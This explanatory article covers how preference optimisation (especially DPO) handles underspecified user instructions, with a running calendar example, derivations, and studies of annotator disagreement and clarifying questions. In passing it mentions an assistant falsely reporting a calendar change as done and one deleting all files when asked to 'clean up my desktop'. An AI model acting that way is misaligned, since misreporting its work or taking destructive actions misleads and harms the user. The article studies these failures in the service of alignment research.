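# Preference Optimisation for Underspecified Instructions, and How Fidelity to User Intent Is Measured

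## Underspecified requests, user intent and preference optimisation

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text and can write out a likely one. To turn one into an assistant, developers train it further on examples of good behaviour. Much of this training uses comparisons, in which someone marks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Training on such comparisons is called preference optimisation. Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), is one of its simplest forms.

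An instruction is *underspecified* when it fits several outputs, only some of which the user would accept. Most everyday requests are underspecified to some degree, but usually nobody notices because the listener fills the gap correctly. Developers hope that preference training makes models better at filling it too. Whether it does depends partly on how they check. One easy check is to score how similar the output is to a reference text, an answer prepared in advance. But users care about *intent fidelity*, the degree to which the output or action is what the user meant, and a model could improve its score without improving much on fidelity.

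### One request with three gaps

Suppose a user has two meetings with Dana this week, on Tuesday and Thursday, both at 2 pm. The user tells an assistant that can edit the calendar, "Push my meeting with Dana to later." The user means Tuesday's meeting and wants it at 4 pm the same day.

The phrase "my meeting with Dana" is ambiguous because it fits two entries in the calendar. A person could list both and ask whether the user means the Tuesday or the Thursday meeting.

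"Later" is vague, which is a different problem. The word doesn't specify how much later, so 2:15, 4 pm and next Monday all qualify, and nobody can name the minute at which a delay becomes long enough to count. A question can still help, but the user has to supply a time instead of choosing between two meanings.

The request also doesn't mention telling Dana. An omission like this is probably the easiest gap to miss, since a model can interpret every word correctly without noticing that there was anything to decide. Many calendar programs email the other attendees by default whenever an event moves, which settles the question without the user or the model thinking about it. Other omissions are whether to keep the meeting's length and what to do if Dana is busy at 4.

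A *reading* is one way of filling in all the gaps. Even if the assistant considers only start times every half hour from 2:30 to 5 pm on the original day, two possible meetings, six times and two choices about notifying Dana give 24 readings. The user would accept one of them, or two if the notification doesn't matter.

Whether an instruction is underspecified depends on what the assistant can see as well as on the wording. The request would not be ambiguous if the calendar held only one Dana meeting, and "later" would be much less vague if the user were free on Tuesday only at 4 pm. Past behaviour may also supply what the request omits, for example if this user always writes to people before moving their meetings. Giving the assistant access to more of this information can therefore sometimes resolve the underspecification without any training.

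Chang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM Alignment*, group words with several meanings and vague words together as "fuzzy" language and describe two ways models mishandle it. A model may fill the gap with whatever its training data favours, or it may settle on a default explanation without asking the user. This grouping is reasonable for a survey of failures, but it obscures the fact that these problems need different remedies. A clarifying question that offers two options works well for the ambiguity in the Dana request but rather badly for the vagueness. Interpreting fuzzy words better also won't help with a detail that the user never mentioned.

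### What the user meant

Here, *intent* means the outcome the user wants from a request, including anything the wording leaves out.

The literal wording of a request is usually the best evidence available of what the user intends, but a response can match the wording without giving the user what they want. For example, if a user asks an assistant to push Tuesday's 2:00 pm meeting to later and it moves the meeting to 2:01 pm, it has followed the instruction, but the user would be right to find the change useless.

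Intent is also distinct from the user's deeper interests. Suppose the user wants the delay to put off an awkward conversation, but would be better off having it at 2 pm. The user still intends to meet at 4 pm. An assistant that quietly leaves the meeting at 2 pm may have done the user some good, or may have misjudged the situation, but it has not done what the user meant.

This line is not always sharp. Suppose Dana leaves work at 3:30 on Tuesdays. Is the intent "4 pm", or "a later time when we can both be there"? One rough test is to imagine telling the user the missing fact. Almost anyone who learned that Dana would be gone would drop 4 pm, because the plan was for both people to be there. A user who is told that postponing is a bad habit may well agree and postpone anyway. The fact about Dana corrects a detail of the outcome the user wanted, while the remark about bad habits is an argument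 for wanting a different outcome.

A user's intent can also differ from what most users would want. Suppose that of every hundred people who send this message on a Monday, seventy mean the next meeting, on Tuesday, and thirty mean the one after, on Thursday. With no other information, Tuesday is the sensible guess, but what most users mean is only evidence of what this user meant. If this user meant Thursday, the assistant that moved Tuesday's meeting got it wrong, and a model that always takes the majority reading will be wrong for all thirty who meant Thursday. This distinction strongly affects what preference pairs teach when users mean different things by the same words.

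Users also don't always have a complete intent. The person who wrote to the assistant may have had no view about notifying Dana until somebody raised it. On details like that, the person would be content with a range of outcomes, and there is no existing preference to infer. This is why the definition of an underspecified instruction refers to outputs the user would *accept*.

### What developers say they want

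The idea that a model should act on unstated wishes goes back at least to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, which did much to establish training on human comparisons for assistants. The paper set the goal of acting in accordance with the user's intention, including explicit intentions, such as following the instruction, and implicit ones, such as staying truthful and avoiding harm. The people who compared the outputs had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what someone else had wanted, and the InstructGPT researchers acknowledged that these guesses could be wrong.

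OpenAI now sets out its aims in the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. In a version since superseded, OpenAI (2025) asked the model to consider an instruction's underlying intent and context as well as its literal wording. When the intent was unclear, the model was to give a robust answer or a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate. By default, it should assume that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being", and it should avoid trivial questions. The Model Spec also set a firm limit on what the model could do on its own initiative. It could advise a user on a difficult situation with a colleague, but it should never message the colleague unprompted.

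For the Dana request, the average-person default favours Tuesday. OpenAI also told agents that are unsure what the user wants to minimise the expected irreversible costs of a misunderstanding, and it listed sending emails among the side effects to watch. Moving a calendar entry is easy to undo, unlike sending Dana an email. Under that guidance, the assistant would probably move Tuesday's meeting, say which one it moved and to when, and ask before writing to Dana. One could also argue that the assistant should ask first, because a question isn't trivial when two meetings are equally plausible, and the 2025 text doesn't settle the matter.

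OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company said that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't explicitly address the situation. The first of the new Spec's five values is faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. The same summary says that the model should not infer that a user wants a particular perspective merely from what it thinks the user would like to hear.

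In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns against two opposite errors. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not fully anticipate, while a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for the user's. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, summarises the change as a request to grasp what people want and not follow instructions word for word, which covers mainly the first error. To avoid both, OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information or to a chance to think more deliberately. The model can raise such considerations, for instance before someone sends an angry email, but it should not treat its guess about what the user will conclude as the user's choice.

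This sets nearly the same target as the definition of intent above, which goes beyond the literal wording but stops short of the user's deeper interests. The assistant may mention that Dana has been waiting a week for this conversation, but if the user still wants 4 pm, the assistant should go with that time.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models, and the company uses it in training. It separates a person's immediate desires from their final goals and from background standards they would not think to state. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret immediate desires neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several options, so giving only one would be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content rewritten. To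 serve a person's final goals, Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing the one it was asked about, but not necessarily fix them.

In the Dana case, the immediate desire is to move the meeting to 4 pm. The final goal might be to gain two hours to finish some slides. The background standards would include keeping the meeting the same length and not dropping the other attendees. Intent here covers the immediate desire and the background standards. The final goal mainly helps identify the immediate desire, since someone who needs two more hours for slides probably does not mean 2:30.

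All of these documents describe aims, which are not evidence of how often a model moves the right meeting. Constantin notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Developers still have to train the model to behave as intended, and they can use preference pairs to do so.

### From demonstrations to preference pairs

The older method for training on human comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts with *supervised fine-tuning*. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and training makes the model more likely to produce them. The probability that the model gives response y to prompt x is written π(y | x). A model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so π(y | x) is the product of the token probabilities, and log π(y | x) is the sum of their logarithms. Supervised fine-tuning minimises −log π(y | x)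 for the responses that people wrote.

A demonstration contains one good answer and no information about bad ones. Suppose the demonstration for the Dana request is "Done: Tuesday's meeting with Dana is now at 4 pm." Training raises the probability of that sentence. But the worst plausible answer, "Done: Thursday's meeting with Dana is now at 4 pm", differs by only one word, so a model that has learned to produce the shared words has learned most of both answers.

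A *preference pair* consists of one prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Here the Tuesday sentence would be the chosen response and the Thursday sentence the rejected one, so the two differ only in the word that matters. Rafailov and colleagues point out that relative judgements of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Choosing the better of two replies takes less effort than writing a good one.

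In RLHF, developers use the pairs to train a second model, the reward model, to score each response. They then use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. This works, but it requires training several models and repeatedly generating text from the language model during training. In theory, DPO achieves the same goal with a single loss function on the pairs. The derivation takes four steps.

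### Deriving the DPO loss

The first step is an assumption about how preferences arise. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, gives each response a hidden reward r(x, y) and turns the two rewards into a probability that a person prefers one response to the other. With y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one (w and l for "winning" and "losing"), the formula is

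p(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = exp(r(x, y_w)) / [exp(r(x, y_w)) + exp(r(x, y_l))] = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 about 88%. Only the difference matters: adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing, and the last step will need this.

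Next comes the goal of training. RLHF looks for the model π that maximises

average reward of the responses π gives − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the responses that π produces, and it is zero when the two models agree exactly. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a language model that moves far from π_ref can get high rewards for bad responses. The penalty also stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

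The third step is to solve this maximisation, and it has an exact solution:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best model is the reference model with the probability of each response y reweighted by exp(r(x, y) / β). Dividing by Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why this is the solution, rearrange the formula so that the reward stands alone:

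r(x, y) = β · log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

For any given prompt, substituting this expression for r into the objective cancels the π_ref terms and leaves β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). Z(x) does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are the same, so the maximum is at π = π_r.

A small example shows the effect of β. Suppose the reference model moves Tuesday's meeting half the time and Thursday's the other half, and the reward for moving Tuesday's is 0.2 higher. With β at 1, the best model chooses Tuesday's about 55% of the time. With β at 0.1, it does so about 88% of the time, because the difference in reward is multiplied by ten before the exponential is taken.

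One can't use the formula for π_r directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. The fourth step gets rid of it. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so β · log Z(x) is the same for both, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards. Subtract one from the other and Z(x) disappears. Replacing π_r with the model in training, π_θ (θ stands for its adjustable parameters), and taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed label gives the DPO loss:

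L_DPO = −log σ( β · log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β · log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) )

averaged over all the pairs in the dataset. Everything in it is easy to compute: two models, two responses, four log-probabilities. There is no separate reward model, because the quantity β · log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) does its job. Nor does the KL penalty appear as a separate term. As Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, it is implicit in the comparison with the reference model.

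The derivation assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. If they don't, training still runs, but the claim that minimising the loss solves the RLHF problem no longer holds. When every label for a prompt agrees, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows, so no finite gap is the best one, and the restraint that β was supposed to provide weakens.

### One pair in numbers

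Suppose the Tuesday sentence is the chosen response, the Thursday sentence is the rejected one, and β = 0.1. Suppose also that after some training, log(π_θ / π_ref) is +2 for the Tuesday sentence and −1 for the Thursday sentence. The Tuesday sentence is now about 7.4 times as probable as it was under the reference model (e² ≈ 7.4), and the Thursday sentence about 0.37 times as probable (e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37).

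The *margin*, the quantity inside σ, is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3. Then σ(0.3) ≈ 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574 ≈ 0.55, using natural logarithms throughout. At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69. The odds of Tuesday over Thursday have therefore risen by a factor of about 20 (e³), while the loss has fallen by only 0.14.

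| Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Implied probability of the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| −1 | −4 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| −1 | +2 | −0.3 | 0.43 | 0.85 |

In the row with −1 and −4, the loss is the same 0.55, but the chosen response has become less probable than it was before training, and the rejected response has fallen further. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so a falling DPO loss doesn't by itself mean that the model has become more likely to move Tuesday's meeting. The lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair, which could be better or worse than either of the two.

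DPO also trains on two bad responses just as readily as on a good one and a bad one. If both candidates move Thursday's meeting, one to 4 pm and one to 6 pm, a labeller may prefer 4 pm, and DPO will then make that response more likely relative to the other. The loss does not account for the fact that the user would have accepted neither.

Rafailov and colleagues derive the gradient, the direction in which training changes the model. Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The change is multiplied by β and by a weight equal to one minus the implied probability in the table. A pair that the model ranks wrongly therefore gets a larger weight (0.57 in the bottom row) than one it already ranks correctly (0.43 for a margin of 0.3). Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weight can make the model degenerate.

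Both sentences in the Dana pair start with "Done:" and follow identical text, so the gradient's upward and downward pushes on that opening cancel exactly. They first differ at the name of the day. The words after it match again but follow different text, so the pushes on them cancel only roughly. The pair therefore targets the choice of day much more precisely than a demonstration would. This precision depends on the two responses differing in the right place. If the Thursday reply had been curt and the Tuesday reply friendly, the same label would have rewarded friendliness along with the correct day.

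In practice, a developer samples two responses per prompt from the fine-tuned model, collects preference labels, and minimises the loss with that same model as the reference. If the developer has someone else's preference pairs but not the model that produced them, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses and using that as the reference. Their tests used models with up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than RLHF with the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, and it matched or improved response quality in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. These results are decent evidence that DPO optimises preferences well, but none of the tasks was designed around a user who had left out something specific and could later say whether the model had got it right.

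### Inferring the intent and carrying it out

To handle the Dana request correctly, the assistant has to work out that the user means Tuesday at 4 pm and then make that change in the calendar. It can fail at either step and still succeed at the other. It may wrongly choose Thursday and move Thursday's meeting without error, or it may understand that the user means Tuesday at 4 pm but enter 4 am, edit the wrong event, or report the move as done without having made it.

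OpenAI made much the same distinction in its 2025 list of risks. It classed misunderstanding the task under misaligned goals, as when a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. Execution errors were mistakes by an assistant that had understood the task, such as giving an incorrect medication dosage. The October 2026 Spec dropped this distinction, and Mowshowitz, who compared it with an earlier version, would have kept it. Chang and colleagues also treat reasoning about the user's intention and generating a reliable response as separate stages, each with its own typical failures.

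The reason for separating inference of user intent from execution is mostly practical. Suppose one model infers the user's intent correctly 60% of the time and, when it does, carries out the request correctly 95% of the time. Another infers intent correctly 95% of the time and then executes correctly 60% of the time. If a wrong inference never leads to the right result by luck, both models succeed on 57% of requests. A developer who saw only that figure could not tell which model needed better inference and which needed better execution.

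DPO, in the form derived above, does not separate them either. Its loss uses a single log-probability for the whole response, and the label shows only that one response was preferred to another. The Thursday response may lose because of the wrong day, a clumsy calendar edit, or the tone of the confirmation message, but the preference pair does not include the reason.

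## What preference pairs teach when the intent is unwritten

When a prompt is vague, an annotator's preference often depends on how they interpret it. Suppose two annotators compare two replies to "Push my meeting with Dana to later." One reply moves the meeting to Tuesday and the other moves it to Thursday. The first annotator assumes the user means Tuesday and marks that reply as chosen, while the second assumes Thursday and does the opposite. Neither has made a mistake, but the dataset keeps only the prompt, the replies and the labels, so it contains two contradictory labels with no explanation.

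*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines *hidden context* as anything that affects people's feedback but that the model doesn't get as input. This can include an annotator's income or how they interpreted the labelling instructions. When an instruction is underspecified, the hidden context is the annotator's guess at the user's intent.

### How often annotators disagree

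*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets whose prompts come mostly from real users. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs. A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless they gave only ties and slight preferences. By that measure, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

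The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find out why. A disagreement could have several causes, and an underspecified task contributed to 20% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2. For example, when one prompt told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program), one response described the server in prose, while the other displayed a command prompt and asked what to do next. Disagreements about length were more common, at 38% and 44%, and errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%.

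Multiplying these figures suggests that people read the task differently in roughly 8% of all MultiPref pairs and 5% of HelpSteer2 pairs. This is a rough estimate from small samples, and it probably understates how many prompts are vague, because a pair looks unanimous when all four annotators happen to make the same assumption about a vague request. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which curated preference data to train reward models, reports that trained annotators kept meeting ambiguous or context-dependent pairs even under a structured protocol.

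Developers often reduce several labels to one by majority vote, which makes minority readings even rarer. If 60% of annotators assume Tuesday, a vote among five of them picks the Tuesday reply about 68% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that even reward models trained on every label gave one response a higher reward by about as much when annotators were divided as when they agreed. When the researchers used a small gap in reward to identify divisive pairs, standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models that predicted a mean and a variance for each response, and learned from the whole spread of labels, scored 0.58 and 0.62 and predicted which response people preferred just as accurately.

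### How one reward absorbs several readings

Training still has to produce some ordering of the responses from contradictory labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out which one. Take all the possible responses to one prompt, compare every pair equally often, and write p(a, b) for the share of comparisons that response a wins against response b. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero, which gives one equation for every response a:

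Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b)

Both sums run over the other responses. The right side is the *Borda count* of a, named after a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for each rival that a voter ranks lower. (Siththaranjan and colleagues use an average instead of a sum, which doesn't affect the order.) The left side is larger for responses with larger fitted rewards. So the fitted rewards rank the responses in the same order as their Borda counts, whatever the hidden context was.

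Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) extended the result to DPO in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. With enough data, the ratio π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ranks responses in the same order as their Borda counts. The final probability also depends on the reference model, so a response that is much more likely under that model can remain the most likely one despite a lower Borda count.

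Hidden context is often harmless. If it only adds noise that is independent and identically distributed across responses, the Borda order usually matches the order of average value to users. Occasional careless labels roughly fit this condition. Different readings of an instruction do not, because the same fact that makes the Tuesday reply right makes the Thursday reply wrong.

### Sixty users mean Tuesday and forty mean Thursday

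Suppose 60% of the users who send the Dana request mean Tuesday's meeting and 40% mean Thursday's. There are three possible responses: A moves Tuesday's meeting, B moves Thursday's, and C asks which one the user means. Each user ranks moving the right meeting first, asking second, and moving the wrong meeting last. Users label the pairs themselves, so no annotator has to guess what they meant.

A beats B in 60% of comparisons. It also beats C in 60%, because users who mean Tuesday would rather have the job done than answer a question. C beats A among the 40% of users who mean Thursday, and beats B among the 60% who mean Tuesday. Adding each response's win rates gives Borda scores of 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C.

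By symmetry, the fitted rewards are t for A, −t for B and 0 for C. The equation for A becomes σ(2t) + σ(t) = 1.2, which gives t ≈ 0.27. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives the three responses equal probability, a response with reward r gets a weight of exp(r / 0.1), which is about 15 for A, 0.07 for B and 1 for C. After training, the model moves Tuesday's meeting about 93% of the time.

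Suppose that moving the right meeting is worth 1 to the user and asking is worth 0.8, since it takes a moment of the user's time. Moving the wrong meeting is worth −10, perhaps because the calendar emails Dana automatically and Dana rearranges the day. The average value of A is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4.

| Response | Borda score | Fitted reward | Probability after training | Average value to users |
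|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: move Tuesday's meeting | 1.2 | +0.27 | 93% | −3.4 |
| B: move Thursday's meeting | 0.8 | −0.27 | 0.4% | −5.6 |
| C: ask which one | 1.0 | 0 | 6% | 0.8 |

Asking for clarification is the best response by a wide margin, but the trained model asks about one time in sixteen. More labels wouldn't help, because the calculation already uses the exact shares.

Asking (C) remains the best choice as long as a wrong move is worth less than 0.5, so the result doesn't depend on a value as extreme as −10. If the user can easily move the meeting back, a wrong move might be worth 0.7, and A would then average 0.88 and beat asking. Every user still ranks the three responses in the same order, so the labels are identical, and an algorithm given only those labels can't distinguish the two cases.

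Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons, no algorithm can always recover the order of the average values. Shirali and colleagues show that the impossibility also holds for annotators who choose with some randomness, as long as nobody records who gave which label. In that case, people's hesitation over close calls does not reveal enough about how much they care to guarantee recovering the order.

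Maximising average value may not always be the right goal for a developer. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. In their example, though, ignoring how strongly people hold their preferences causes harm. Most users of a college admissions chatbot come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which spares the majority a small annoyance but deprives poorer students of information they need.

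The Dana example also favoured asking for clarification, because it had users rank asking second. Asking may do worse when the labels come from a judge model (a language model that grades another model's output). In a test by Zhang and colleagues on underspecified prompts, a judge model gave clarifying questions an average score of 6.94 out of 10, compared with 8.48 for responses that covered several readings. They also found six underspecified prompts in a public benchmark where one model had asked for clarification. The benchmark's judge marked that response as the loser in five of the six cases, which is consistent with the scores, though the sample is too small to prove much.

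### The choice of responses also matters

In that example, no response does better than A against any opponent (A and C both beat B 60% of the time), so no other response would overtake A if the data contained a different mix of responses. With more readings, the mix can matter a great deal. Suppose there are three Dana meetings, which 55%, 25% and 20% of users mean, and users don't care which wrong meeting moves. If the four responses (three moves and a question) appear equally often, asking has the highest Borda count. It loses narrowly to moving the meeting most users mean, but it beats the other two moves by a wider margin than that move does. If those two make up only 10% of the responses each, and the question and the move most users want make up 40% each, that move has the highest count.

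A developer might well collect data like this unintentionally. In the usual DPO procedure, the responses come from the fine-tuned model, and a model that already tends to choose the first meeting will seldom produce the alternatives that compare poorly with asking.

Shirali and colleagues show that this dependence on sampling persists with infinite data. To see how often it might matter, they estimated group preferences from 1,519 questions in Pew opinion surveys. Changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the winner for 136. Survey answers differ from chatbot replies, but the results suggest that the problem can arise without carefully chosen numbers.

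### Three kinds of disagreement behind the same labels

A developer who notices split labels may still not know what to do about them. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) considers three explanations for an even split between annotators on a pair. Annotators might be choosing more or less at random, in which case the developer should average out the noise. Half might firmly prefer one response and half the other, which calls for different answers for different people. Or they might have no preference and have picked only because the form required it, which is a reason to ask the user or abstain. All three produce the same anonymous labels, so no statistical test on those labels can distinguish them.

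Small changes to data collection can help show why annotators disagree. One change is to show some annotators the same pair twice. Suppose an instruction doesn't specify a day, and 60% of annotators always assume Tuesday while 40% always assume Thursday. Two randomly chosen annotators will disagree 48% of the time, but each annotator will make the same choice both times. If instead every annotator picks Tuesday with 60% probability each time, the disagreement rate is 48% both between annotators and between one annotator's two choices. The gap between these rates measures the stable part of the disagreement. Adding an "I can't say" button reveals how many annotators had no preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested these estimates only on synthetic data built to match their theory.

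When annotators disagree about a vague prompt but each repeats the same choice, they may not be showing what the user wanted. Annotators usually didn't write the prompt, so one who twice picks the response about Tuesday's meeting may just habitually assume that the prompt means the next meeting. These choices are evidence of how people read the prompt, but much weaker evidence of what its writer wanted.

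Another option is to collect rankings of three or more responses. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis) shows that binary comparisons are not enough to identify hidden types of user, while rankings of at least three responses are. Its version of DPO estimates the types and trains a model for each. The developer then has what *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes as a committee of behaviours, and still needs a rule for choosing among them. This approach could work well for a lasting preference, such as one for short answers. It would help less with Dana, since the same user may mean Tuesday this week and Thursday next week.

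A more direct approach is to make the context part of the input. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) proposes stating a context first and then learning which response people prefer given that context. In DPO, this means replacing π(y | x) with π(y | x, c). If c specifies that the user means Tuesday, everyone can agree that A is best, and the contradiction disappears. But ordinary preference datasets don't include c, so developers need to get it elsewhere, for instance by judging a response by the user's later messages or by using one of the three methods below.

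### Making a precise prompt vague

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, remove most of the stated intent from their prompts. The tasks are fixing software bugs and answering research questions from documents. They instruct a language model to rewrite each prompt, keeping at most one key detail. This cut the average software prompt from 193.8 words to 11.4 and the average research prompt from 97.1 to 17.8.

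The original prompt, which fully states what the user wants, becomes a *hidden specification* that the agent can't read. Another language model, the *simulated user*, can read it and uses it to answer the agent's questions. In the Dana case, the hidden specification might be "Move Tuesday's 2 pm meeting with Dana to 4 pm and don't email Dana", and the agent would receive only the short request.

Sun and colleagues train the agent with reinforcement learning rather than DPO. The agent attempts each task eight times, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. Each score starts with the result of the task. It gains 0.05 if the simulated user could answer every question from the hidden prompt, and loses 0.1 or 0.5 for each question that went beyond that prompt, depending on how much effort an answer would take. The score also depends on whether the agent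 respected the user's preferences about questions, such as wanting only one at a time.

This changes what the agent learns about a 60/40 request. Counting only the choice of day, an agent that always guesses Tuesday earns an average of 0.6 for the task. An agent that asks and then moves the right meeting earns 1, so training favours asking. If a developer used the hidden specification only to label A against B, training wouldn't teach the agent to ask. Each label would be correct for its own user, but 60% would favour A and 40% would favour B, so DPO would again train the agent to move Tuesday's meeting nearly every time. The agent does better in the task because it can ask for the missing detail before it acts.

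In principle, a numerical score can also reflect how bad a mistake is, unlike a pairwise label. Sun and colleagues make little use of this, because their algorithm clips the total score to between 0 and 1, so a wrong move scored −10 would count the same as one scored 0.

One study measured how well agents found the functions that a bug fix had to change, using F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed functions and wrongly identified ones. When agents couldn't ask questions, they scored 44.11 on vague prompts and 64.50 on precise ones. Letting the untrained model ask didn't help, because it asked poor questions. With questions allowed, training raised the score on vague prompts from 38.59 to 56.26. The agent asked questions on half of the vague software tasks before training and on all of them afterwards, but still seldom asked when the prompt was precise.

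The method depends on how the rewriting model removes details, which may not resemble what people leave out. In one rewritten research prompt, the user asks what colour shirt "they" were wearing when they went missing in 2018, without identifying them. Nobody could infer who is meant, so the agent can only ask or search blindly. People more often leave out what seems obvious to them. A user who asks to move their only meeting with Dana won't name the day, and the agent should find the meeting in the calendar and move it. The training teaches an agent to notice that a detail is missing, but gives it less practice at working out details from context.

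The simulated user also always has the specification. In a study with 33 programmers, participants praised the trained agent's clarifying questions, but some complained that it asked too many questions or overly generic ones, and that it kept returning to the same point when they couldn't supply a detail.

### Inferring who would prefer each response

Developers who already have preference pairs can try to reconstruct the missing context. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a prompt and its two responses, and asked it for a persona, a description of a user who would prefer one of them. They did this for both the chosen and the rejected responses. If one answer is short and the other thorough, the personas might be someone who likes directness and someone who wants every angle covered.

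GPT-4o checked each persona by reading it with both responses and choosing the one that user would prefer. It picked the intended response for 91% of the personas from the best open-weight model tested, and people agreed with its verdicts 90% of the time. Human raters found the personas for rejected responses about as plausible as those for chosen responses, but thought they would apply to somewhat fewer people.

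They then added each chosen response's persona to its prompt and ran DPO. They compared the resulting model with an ordinary DPO model that received the same personas at inference but had never trained on them. A judge model compared the two on tailoring and general quality, and the results were averaged into a score where 0 means an even match and 100 means winning every comparison that wasn't a tie. The persona-trained model scored 13.4 with personas inferred from chosen responses and 23.7 with those inferred from rejected ones. So ordinary DPO had learned to serve common preferences fairly well but was weaker on unusual ones, as one would expect from the Borda result. Eight students also wrote their own personas and rated the answers. They found the persona-trained model clearly better tailored on one dataset and slightly better on the other.

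These results show that the model learned to use a persona. They don't show that it can work one out, because the user or the developer has to supply it each time. (A-IPO, a variant of DPO, tries to close this gap by having the model infer the intent itself.)

An inferred persona may also not match the annotator's actual reason. The 91% figure means that the persona would explain the choice, but many false explanations would too. An annotator may have chosen the thorough answer because the short one contained a mistake. For the Dana pair, a model could write that the user "is anxious about tomorrow and prefers to deal with the nearest commitment first", which fits the Tuesday label but may be invented. Personas describe lasting traits, while the choice between two meetings usually depends on something that happened that week.

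Balepur and colleagues trained a model to follow personas and found that it treated every persona as harmless and relevant. An odd or malicious persona could therefore lead it to give inaccurate or biased answers.

### Taking rejected responses from the wrong prompt

Mutual Information Preference Optimization (MIPO) makes preference pairs without annotators. In *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*, Nam, Li and Jaques (2026) use the reference model's answer to a prompt x as the chosen response, and the same model's answer to a different, randomly picked prompt as the rejected response. They then run standard DPO as if both were answers to x.

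The reward that DPO learns from such pairs has an exact form. If someone shows you two responses and says that one came from x and the other from a random prompt, Bayes's rule gives the probability that y₁ is the one from x:

σ( log(π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁)) − log(π_ref(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂)) )

Here π_ref(y) is the average probability of y over all prompts. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward log(π_ref(y | x) / π_ref(y)), called *pointwise mutual information*. The reward is high for responses that are much more likely after this prompt than after others, so training discourages generic answers.

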